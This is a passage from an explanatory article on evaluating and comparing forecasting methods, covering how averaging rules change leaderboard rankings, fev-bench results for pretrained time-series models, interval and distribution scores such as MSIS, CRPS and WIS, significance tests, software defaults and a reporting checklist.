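A has the best arithmetic mean because it does not do badly on any task. B has the best geometric mean because cutting the error by 90% on one task outweighs being 20% worse than the baseline on the other three. C has the best average rank because it is slightly better than A on three tasks, and ranks don't measure how badly it failed on the fourth.

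Changing the baseline doesn't affect the ranking by geometric mean, as with Davydenko and Fildes's AvgRelMAE. Shchur and colleagues give this as one reason for using the geometric mean. A new baseline can change the ranking by arithmetic mean, however. If B's errors replace the original baseline's, B's arithmetic mean becomes 1, while A's rises to 2.8 and C's to 3.0, so B ranks first.

The average rank doesn't need a baseline, but it depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose we add the baseline, which scores 1 on every task, and a fifth method, which scores 1.1 on every task. Both beat C on task 4, so C's average rank worsens to 2.25. Since neither beats A on any task, A's average rank stays at 2.00, which now puts it ahead of C.

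GIFT-Eval uses both the geometric mean of ratios and the average rank. fev-bench reports closely related quantities:

- The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of a model's error ratios to the seasonal naive forecast. Before averaging, the benchmark limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme result cannot dominate.
- The win rate is the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win.

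The win rate gives the same order as the average rank. With M models, a model's average rank is 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − win rate). In the example with three methods, C wins 62.5% of its comparisons, so its average rank is 1 + 2 × 0.375 = 1.75. Shchur and colleagues also prove that Elo-style ratings, which estimate each model's strength from pairwise wins, give the same order when every model takes part in every task. In that case, a leaderboard's average ranks, win rates and Elo ratings all produce the same ranking.

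### Do the leading models change places?

The February 2026 version of the fev-bench paper gives results for 15 models. The table shows ten of them, and higher numbers are better. The first eight are pretrained models. The statistical ensemble is similar to Petropoulos and Svetunkov's M4 entry.

| Model | Win rate, MASE | Win rate, SQL | Skill score, MASE | Skill score, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
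| Chronos-2 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 76.9 | 82.7 | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 30.2 | 42.2 |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.9 | 70.2 | 28.2 | 40.7 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 27.3 | 39.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 60.8 | 64.4 | 26.5 | 38.9 |
| TabPFN-TS | 58.7 | 63.0 | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| Sundial | 53.4 | 46.0 | 24.7 | 33.4 |
| Statistical ensemble | 48.5 | 45.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| Seasonal naive | 21.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

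Chronos-2 ranks first in every column. Amazon researchers developed both Chronos-2 and the benchmark. Chronos-2's skill score of 47.3% on SQL means its geometric mean loss is 52.7% of the seasonal naive forecast's.

The models rank in nearly the same order on MASE and SQL. Only TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 swap places when ranked by skill score. No models swap places when ranked by win rate, although Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt are tied on SQL.

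How the scores are combined matters more. On both metrics, TabPFN-TS ranks seventh of these ten by win rate and fifth by skill score. It is one of two pretrained models here that can use additional information, and both did better than the rest on tasks that provide it. Large gains on some tasks would raise a skill score more than a win rate.

The contrast is greater among the older statistical methods. On SQL, automatic exponential smoothing has a win rate of 33.7%, ahead of the Theta method's 27.1%. But exponential smoothing's skill score is −26.8%, against 5.5% for Theta, which means its geometric mean loss is 27% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's. Exponential smoothing probably produced a few extremely poor sets of quantiles, as some of these models did in Wang and colleagues' work on M4.

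Shchur and colleagues tested which gaps were robust by resampling the 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the pairwise comparisons on SQL each time. Chronos-2's lead was statistically significant. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate, so their swapped ranks under MASE and SQL are weak evidence of a real difference.

The benchmark also substitutes scores in two cases. A model that fails on a task is given the seasonal naive forecast's score, as the statistical ensemble was on 11 tasks. A pretrained model whose training data overlapped with a task is given Chronos-Bolt's score on that task. This happened to Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks, so its near-tie with Chronos-Bolt partly reflects identical scores.

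### MSIS against coverage in 2026

Researchers still use MSIS and ACD to evaluate new interval methods. *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LbCNNM-MQR, which estimates an upper bound with modified quantile regression and places the lower bound the same distance below the point forecast. The method then widens the interval by an amount based on its errors over the last part of the in-sample data.

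The paper compares the method with three statistical models and two neural networks, DeepAR and DeepTCN. The electricity dataset contains 321 hourly series, and the traffic dataset contains 862.

| Method | M4: MSIS | M4: ACD | Electricity: MSIS | Electricity: ACD | Traffic: MSIS | Traffic: ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LbCNNM-MQR | 16.37 | 0.002 | 8.14 | 0.007 | 12.20 | 0.025 |
| AutoETS | 18.28 | 0.044 | 9.14 | 0.005 | 27.23 | 0.026 |
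| AutoARIMA | 21.69 | 0.093 | 12.29 | 0.024 | 19.69 | 0.009 |
| AutoTheta | 22.83 | 0.136 | 15.73 | 0.039 | 31.53 | 0.048 |
| DeepAR | 38.40 | 0.205 | 9.02 | 0.017 | 9.99 | 0.016 |
| DeepTCN | 34.03 | 0.008 | 10.04 | 0.037 | 11.42 | 0.032 |

On electricity, the new method, LbCNNM-MQR, has the best MSIS and AutoETS has the best ACD. AutoETS's ACD is better by only 0.002, while its MSIS is 12% worse, so LbCNNM-MQR has the stronger case. On traffic, AutoARIMA has the best ACD, but its MSIS is almost twice DeepAR's. The rank correlation between MSIS and ACD is 0.77 on electricity and 0.43 on traffic.

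Coverage and MSIS disagree most on M4. DeepTCN's coverage is within one percentage point of the target, far closer than AutoETS's, but its MSIS is 86% worse. Its intervals must be much too wide for some series or in the wrong place.

LbCNNM-MQR's coverage on M4 also looks better overall than it does group by group. Its ACD is 0.002 overall, but 0.017 on yearly series and between 0.0015 and 0.007 on the other groups. Weighted by the number of series, the group figures give the overall value only if coverage missed the target in one direction on yearly series and in the opposite direction on all the other groups. If all the misses had been in the same direction, the overall ACD would have been 0.006.

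The table includes no M4 entrants. With an MSIS of 16.37, LbCNNM-MQR would have come seventh in the competition. Smyl's winning entry had the same ACD, 0.002, but a lower MSIS of 12.23.

The electricity and traffic results are also less certain than the number of series suggests. Zhu and colleagues trained on 720 hours and tested on the next 96, so each result covers a single four-day period. Unusual weather or a public holiday could have affected hundreds of series at once.

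### Do metrics agree in large samples?

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares write in *ModelRadar* (2025) that most metrics agree on the best forecasting model if the sample is large enough. The same sentence appears in their earlier paper, *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (2024). They cite two studies for the claim, which supports their decision to score forecasts with SMAPE alone in both papers.

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), Koutsandreas, Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos examined whether the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods. In a large empirical comparison, they found only small discrepancies between metrics, especially between those of the same type (percentage, relative or scaled). This supports the claim for point forecasts, but they did not test interval scores. Rankings by point and interval metrics agreed only partly in M4, and hardly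 at all in Islam and Mohammed's results for intermittent demand.

The study also focuses on average ranks, which could make the metrics more likely to agree. If methods are ranked within each series and the ranks are then averaged, MASE gives the same result as mean absolute error, because it divides every method's error on a series by the same number. This removes the unequal weights that separated methods P and Q earlier. A leaderboard that averages the scores themselves keeps those weights, so its metrics may disagree more.

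The other citation does not support the claim at all, because the study compares ways of splitting data rather than metrics. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) studied how to choose a model before seeing the test data. They used 50 machine learning models and 3,111 series, most of them daily series from M4. For each series, they used ten validation methods to estimate every model's error on the first 70% of the data, then checked whether the model with the lowest estimate was also the best on the remaining 30%. They measured accuracy only with root mean squared error, on one-step-ahead point forecasts.

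Its results do suggest why a disagreement about the best model can be harmless. The validation methods found the best of the 50 models only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's, because several models were nearly as good. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the typical gap was larger, at 1.19% or more.

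The 2021 study also compared averaging a model's errors across validation periods with averaging its ranks. The choice never changed the typical loss by more than 0.03 percentage points over the full set of series. The effect was much smaller than in fev-bench, perhaps because the periods came from the same series, so their errors were of similar size. Errors on unrelated tasks can differ widely in size, and the largest can then dominate the average.

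*ModelRadar* shows that the winner can depend on the series, even under one metric. NHITS, a neural network, had the best average SMAPE among 24 methods. But on the tenth of series where the seasonal naive forecast did worst, a version of simple exponential smoothing had the best average. When Cerqueira and colleagues looked only at each method's worst results within that group, NHITS was ahead again. More series would make each of these averages more precise, but the averages would still measure performance on different sets of results.

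## Choosing metrics and reporting a comparison

A fair comparison of forecasting methods depends on making the choices in the right order:

1. Name the decision that the forecast serves and the quantity that the decision needs.
2. Choose a main metric that rewards that quantity, and tell the forecasters what it is.
3. Inspect the data and rule out metrics that fail on them.
4. Fix the seasonal period, the interval level and the averaging rule.
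5. Score the forecasts and look at what lies behind the averages.
6. Test whether the differences exceed noise.

The first four steps should come before anyone sees a result, because an analyst who chooses the settings afterwards can favour one method without meaning to.

### Start from the decision

Suppose a shop orders a perishable product once a week. Each unsold unit costs $2, and each missed sale costs $18 in profit. This is a newsvendor problem, which *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) describes as balancing the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out. The order with the lowest expected cost is the 90% quantile of demand, because 18 / (18 + 2) = 0.9.

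Suppose weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and is independent from week to week. Method R correctly centres its forecast on 100 but uses a standard deviation of only 10. Method S uses the correct standard deviation but centres its forecast on 106. The shop orders the 90% quantile of the forecast from whichever method it uses.

| Long-run average | Method R | Method S |
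|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 100 | 106 |
| MASE (m = 1) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Order | 112.8 | 131.6 |
| Unsold units | 16.0 | 32.1 |
| Missed sales | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | 4.44 | 3.65 |
| Weekly cost | $88.70 | $73.00 |

R has the better MASE but costs 22% more. Pinball loss at the 90% level ranks the two correctly because it equals the weekly cost divided by 20, the sum of the two unit costs. S would still be cheaper if the shop ordered the amount given by the point forecast, at $119 a week against $160 for R. MASE counts S's upward bias as an error, but here it acts as safety stock.

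Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found a similar conflict in real data when they compared 38 forecasting methods on a spare-parts contract where an order counts as filled only if every part in it is available. Across 20,330 orders, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of orders filled was −0.555, so more accurate methods tended to result in fewer filled orders. The most accurate method, a weighted moving average, led to 56% of orders being filled. The share was 86% with Croston's method, which forecasts the size of demands separately from how often they occur and ranked 35th on accuracy.

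Croston's method gave better service than the moving average but also held about 48% more stock. All the methods used the same safety factor, which sets how much stock to hold beyond the mean forecast. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own cost-minimising factor, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. On the less sparse M5 data, accuracy and a simpler measure of service were positively correlated (0.359).

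Other simulations also disagree on whether accurate methods save money. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026), Croston-type methods could lead to much lower costs than more accurate machine learning models on synthetic spare-parts demand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran forecasts for part of the M5 data through a newsvendor simulator, where the learning-based models lowered costs and improved service. A company that knows its costs should therefore simulate its own ordering rule on past data.

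### Take the matching number from each distribution

Kolassa argues that each metric has its own best forecast, so forecasters need to know the metric before they submit a number. If they submit full distributions instead, the evaluator can extract the right number for each metric.

The Darts library lets users choose which quantile of a probabilistic forecast a point metric scores (Unit8, *Metrics*). The 50% quantile, or median, suits MASE, but RMSSE should be computed from the mean, which usually differs from the median when the forecast distribution is skewed.

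According to Bosse, the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution after each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome's size. For the fair die, the relative weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The first outcome has less than half of this total and the first two together have more than half, so 2 had the best MAPE. SMAPE has no such general shortcut, but with a large sample of possible outcomes, a computer can try each one as the forecast and keep the one with the lowest average SMAPE.

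### Inspect the data

Zeros and negative values rule out SMAPE and MAPE. If a series is mostly zeros and forecasts of zero would be useless, MASE is also ruled out as the main metric. Other problems are harder to spot in a summary table, so it helps to plot a sample of series and list the smallest and largest MASE scales.

- **Seasonal peaks.** A 20-unit error is 15% of the shop's December sales of 130 but 26% of its February sales of 78. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that percentage metrics can therefore understate missed peaks, which are often what an electricity supplier cares about most.
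- **Growth, breaks and short histories.** Each can make the in-sample scale unsuitable for the test period.
- **Series that alternate.** If a series switches between 90 and 110, the one-step naive forecast always misses by 20. A method that misses by 10 has a MASE of 0.5 even though forecasting 100 every time would do equally well.

When the in-sample scale is unsuitable, one alternative is the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes. The absolute errors of the shop's seasonal naive forecast totaled 15 units over three months with sales of 265, so its WAPE is 5.7%. A single month with zero sales isn't a problem because the denominator covers the whole test period.

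WAPE is undefined if every outcome is zero, and it can reward forecasts of zero on sparse series. One exceptionally large outcome also inflates the denominator, which makes every other error in the series look smaller.

With several series, the averaging rule matters as well. For methods P and Q, whose outcomes were 1,000 and 20, there are two ways to calculate WAPE:

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
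| Add up errors and outcomes over both series, then divide | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Calculate WAPE for each series, then average | 10.5% | 20.2% |

The first rule suits a company that cares about total units. If a unit of one product is worth more than a unit of another, the company should convert the errors and outcomes to money first. The second rule gives every product the same weight, however little it sells.

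### Fix the settings in advance

The written plan should state the seasonal period as a number rather than leave software to infer it. Shchur and colleagues warn that updates to the pandas data library may change the inferred frequency of a series, and therefore its seasonal period and MASE. *Tafsut* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecasting model, lists the period for each GIFT-Eval task, such as 1 for M4's daily series and 24 for several hourly datasets.

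The interval level needs the same care. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores 80% intervals, so each unit by which an observation falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score, compared with 40 in M4.

The plan should also cover what happens when a method fails to produce a forecast. Chin and colleagues log and count failures but never substitute a benchmark's forecast, because this would make a method appear to cover more series than it does. fev-bench substitutes a score for each failure, which keeps the set of tasks the same for every model. Either rule can work, but leaving failures out of the average without saying so rewards methods that crash on difficult series.

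### Scoring the whole distribution

MSIS judges only two quantiles. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges all of them. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 0 for values below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. A point forecast f is a distribution that jumps from 0 to 1 at f. The squared difference is then 1 between f and y and 0 everywhere else, so the integral is |y − f|, the absolute error.

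The owner's January forecast shows what the distribution adds to the point forecast. The point forecast was 87, and the bell curve had a standard deviation of 5.

| January sales | CRPS of the point forecast | CRPS of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 97 | 10.00 | 7.26 |
| Average, if the bell curve is correct | 3.99 | 2.82 |

The bell curve scores slightly worse when sales are close to 87 but much better when they are far away. CRPS is in the units of the data, so an analyst can divide it by the in-sample scale used in MASE before averaging it over unrelated series.

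Many forecasters publish several intervals instead of a full distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the weighted interval score (WIS) for this format. For a median m and K central intervals, where interval k has a target coverage of 1 − αₖ, it is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval score at αₖ] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the multiplier 2/αₖ in the interval score, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one unit to the sum in brackets, whatever the interval's level. Suppose the owner gives a median of 87, a 50% interval from 83.6 to 90.4 and a 95% interval from 77.2 to 96.8, and sales are 97. The terms for the median, the 50% interval and the 95% interval are 5.0, 8.3 and 0.7, so the WIS is 14.0 / 2.5 = 5.6.

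*EpiFlow* (2026) calls WIS the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, used 11 intervals with coverage from 10% to 98%. WIS also splits into three penalties, for wide intervals, forecasting too high and forecasting too low, which can show why one method beat another.

With many evenly spaced levels, WIS approximates CRPS. Both depend mainly on the centre of the distribution. For a correct normal forecast, quantile levels between 25% and 75% contribute about 66% of the expected CRPS, while those below 2.5% and above 97.5% contribute only 0.6% in total. CRPS can therefore disagree with the 95% interval score, as it does for methods A and B from the comparison of MASE and MSIS. Outcomes there follow a standard normal distribution, A's standard deviation is half what it should be, and B's centre is 0.5 too high.

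| Expected score | Correct forecast | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| WIS, 11 intervals | 0.503 | 0.556 | 0.566 |
| 95% interval score | 4.68 | 8.88 | 5.29 |

A wins on CRPS and, more narrowly, on WIS, even though its 95% intervals miss a third of outcomes. Someone who needs the whole distribution can use CRPS, but should report MSIS beside it if unusually high or low outcomes matter. WIS and CRPS values are not interchangeable. In the table, even the correct forecast has a WIS about 11% below its CRPS, because the hub's extra levels in the tails lower the average.

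The logarithmic score, another common choice, uses only the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first is better on the logarithmic score because its wider distribution gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second is better on WIS, where lower is better, with 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital using the second forecast to plan beds would have prepared more.

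### What to report beside MSIS

A report that gives MSIS should also give the average width of the intervals and the shares of outcomes that fall above and below them. The width should be scaled the same way as MSIS, so that readers can see how much of the score comes from width and how much from penalties.

Coverage by horizon matters too. Suppose a series is a random walk with normal steps of standard deviation 1, and a method gives an interval of ±3.81 around the last observed value at every horizon.

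| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% | 88.0% | 95.0% |

The overall ACD is zero, although the intervals are far too wide at first and too narrow by the end. Average scores also need splitting by horizon. Bracher and colleagues note that scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate the average, especially for cumulative totals, where errors build up.

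### Does the difference exceed noise?

For two forecasts of one series, the usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. With T differences in loss, an average difference d̄ and an estimate σ̂ of their long-run standard deviation, the statistic is

DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂.

A test statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the loss can be any proper score, so the test also works for interval scores and CRPS. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) stresses that the test compares the forecasts, not the models behind them.

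The test assumes that the loss differences keep the same mean and variance over time and that their correlation fades quickly. The long-run standard deviation has to account for that correlation. If 100 differences average −0.6 with a standard deviation of 2.5, DM is −2.4 when they are independent. If each difference instead has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further lag, the long-run standard deviation is √3 times as large and DM shrinks to −1.4, which is not significant.

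Forecasts several steps ahead produce correlated errors because their horizons overlap. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample correction, which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies to inflation forecasts. With N forecasts made h steps ahead, it multiplies DM by

√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N].

For 60 forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.81, so a DM of 2.2 drops to 1.8.

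*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that, even with the correction, the test loses its ability to detect real differences when the correlation is very strong and, beyond some point, often indicates differences that don't exist. Naive benchmarks can cause this because their errors may persist for many periods. In the paper's comparison of a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the test found no significant difference even at short horizons, where the constant forecast was less accurate. It can therefore be harder to show an advantage over a poor benchmark than over a good one.

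#### Interval scores need enough misses

The test also has a weakness with MSIS, because narrower intervals always score better when there are no misses. If one method's intervals are always one unit narrower and neither method misses in 20 periods, all 20 differences are identical. Their standard deviation is zero and DM is infinite, although the data contain no evidence that the narrower intervals are wide enough.

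Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, argues that the number of misses is the real sample size. One simulation used pairs of intervals with equal expected scores, so the test should have favoured the narrower ones only 2.5% of the time. With 250 outcomes and 99% intervals, it favoured them in 12.0% of samples for normal data and 18.6% for fat-tailed data. The error rate was above 5% in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses. Correct 95% intervals need 500 outcomes to reach 25 expected misses.

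A bootstrap-t test corrected most of the problem. It estimates which values chance could produce by repeatedly resampling the periods and recalculating the statistic, instead of assuming a normal distribution. Its error rate was at most 3.6% in every case but one, which had only four expected misses and an error rate of 6.4%. Coelho recommends reporting the number of misses with any such comparison.

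#### Tests over many series

The Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to many related series, according to Bracher and colleagues. Rank-based tests are a common substitute. For two methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences in error by size and checks whether the large ones tend to favour the same method. It assumes that the differences are independent across series and, if the methods are equally good, symmetric around zero. (Hewamalage and colleagues name the rank-sum version instead, which ignores the fact that both methods forecast the same series.)

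For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks them on each series and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, the Nemenyi test finds which pairs differ. Two of k methods differ significantly if their average ranks over N series are further apart than

q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)],

where q comes from a table and grows with k. Chin and colleagues ranked their 38 methods on 31 groups of spare parts, which gave a critical distance of 10.9 ranks. The average ranks of the best 20 methods were only 9.1 apart, so the test could not separate any of them. With 3,100 independent groups, the distance would have been 1.09.

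These tests don't account for the size of the errors, so a method can rank significantly better and still have a worse average MASE. Shchur and colleagues also criticise the Nemenyi test for often being too conservative and for giving only a yes-or-no answer.

A bootstrap that resamples whole series tests the average score itself:

1. Draw as many series as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
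2. Keep every forecast step of each drawn series, and use the same draw for both methods.
3. Recalculate the difference between the methods' average scores.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the differences as a 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. fev-bench and *Tafsut* apply the same idea to whole tasks.

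Resampling whole series matters because errors within a series are correlated. If the score differences at 18 monthly steps have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, resampling each step separately would make the standard error about three times too small.

The bootstrap and the Friedman test both assume that the series are independent draws from the population of interest. If all the test periods include the same recession, both will understate the uncertainty in the comparison. Results from many forecast origins allow a better check. Coelho grouped test windows for seven stock indices by calendar year, then resampled whole years so that shocks shared by the indices stayed together.

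Comparing many methods also increases the risk of finding differences by chance. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, so at the 5% level about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ even if all the methods were equally good. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Choosing one main comparison in advance loses less statistical power.

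### Check the software's defaults

Packages differ in both formulas and defaults:

| Package | Metric | Definition or default |
|---|---|---|
| epftoolbox | SMAPE | Runs from 0 to 2, as in Lightning AI's version |
| aeon | MASE | m = 1 unless the user changes it |
| AutoGluon | MASE | No fixed m by default; infers it from the data's frequency |
| conformalForecast | MSIS | 95% level; the user must supply m |

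aeon's *mean_absolute_scaled_error* shares Yohou's default of m = 1, whereas AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* sets no fixed period, so the two can give different scores for the same monthly forecasts.

For a flat history, aeon and sktime both return a large value. AutoGluon's fev-bench code sets a small minimum for the scale of its squared-error metric, which also avoids dividing by zero but can still produce an enormous score.

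For MSIS, conformalForecast computes the scale from seasonal differences when the period is above 1. The penalty depends on the interval level, which defaults to 95%, so a user who supplies 80% intervals needs to set the level to 80%.

Documentation can also be wrong. epftoolbox's *Accuracy Metrics* states that SMAPE has an undefined mean and infinite variance. But as long as forecast and outcome are not both zero, the formula it gives cannot exceed 2, so the mean and variance must be finite. Readers can easily check a package's MASE and MSIS by scoring the shop's three months and comparing the results with a hand calculation.

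WIS also has more than one definition. An earlier version of the paper by Bracher and colleagues divided by K + 1 instead of K + ½ and gave the median's error twice the weight.

### Which metric to use, and what to publish

| Data or purpose | Suitable main metric | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Positive values well above zero | MASE, or SMAPE if relative errors matter | They weight series differently |
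| Occasional zeros or negative values | MASE | Avoid SMAPE and MAPE |
| Mostly zeros, mean needed | RMSSE | MASE and WAPE can reward forecasting zero |
| Strong growth and long histories | Absolute error of the logarithms, for positive data | MASE's scale may be too small |
| Break in the in-sample data | Error relative to a benchmark on the same test data | Needs several test values per series |
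| Total units or money | WAPE over all series together | Large series dominate; use squared error if means must add up |
| Stock order with known costs | Pinball loss at the cost-based quantile, or simulated cost | MASE can favour the dearer method |
| 95% range | MSIS | Report width and coverage too |
| Many possible uses | CRPS, or WIS for a set of intervals | Add MSIS if the tails matter |

For others to reproduce a score, its publisher must state:

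- the version of the data, any series left out, the forecast origins and the horizon;
- which feature of the distribution the point forecasts represent, such as the mean or median;
- the exact SMAPE formula, its scale and the treatment of 0 / 0;
- the value of m for each frequency, the in-sample values used for the scale, and the rule for a scale of zero;
- the interval level and the two quantiles requested, or all the levels and weights for WIS;
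- the order of averaging over steps, series and datasets, with any weights or limits on extreme values;
- the number of failed forecasts and the scores used in their place;
- the benchmark's scores on the same test data;
- the significance test, its allowance for correlation, the number of comparisons and, for intervals, the number of misses;
- the software, its version and every setting that differs from the default.
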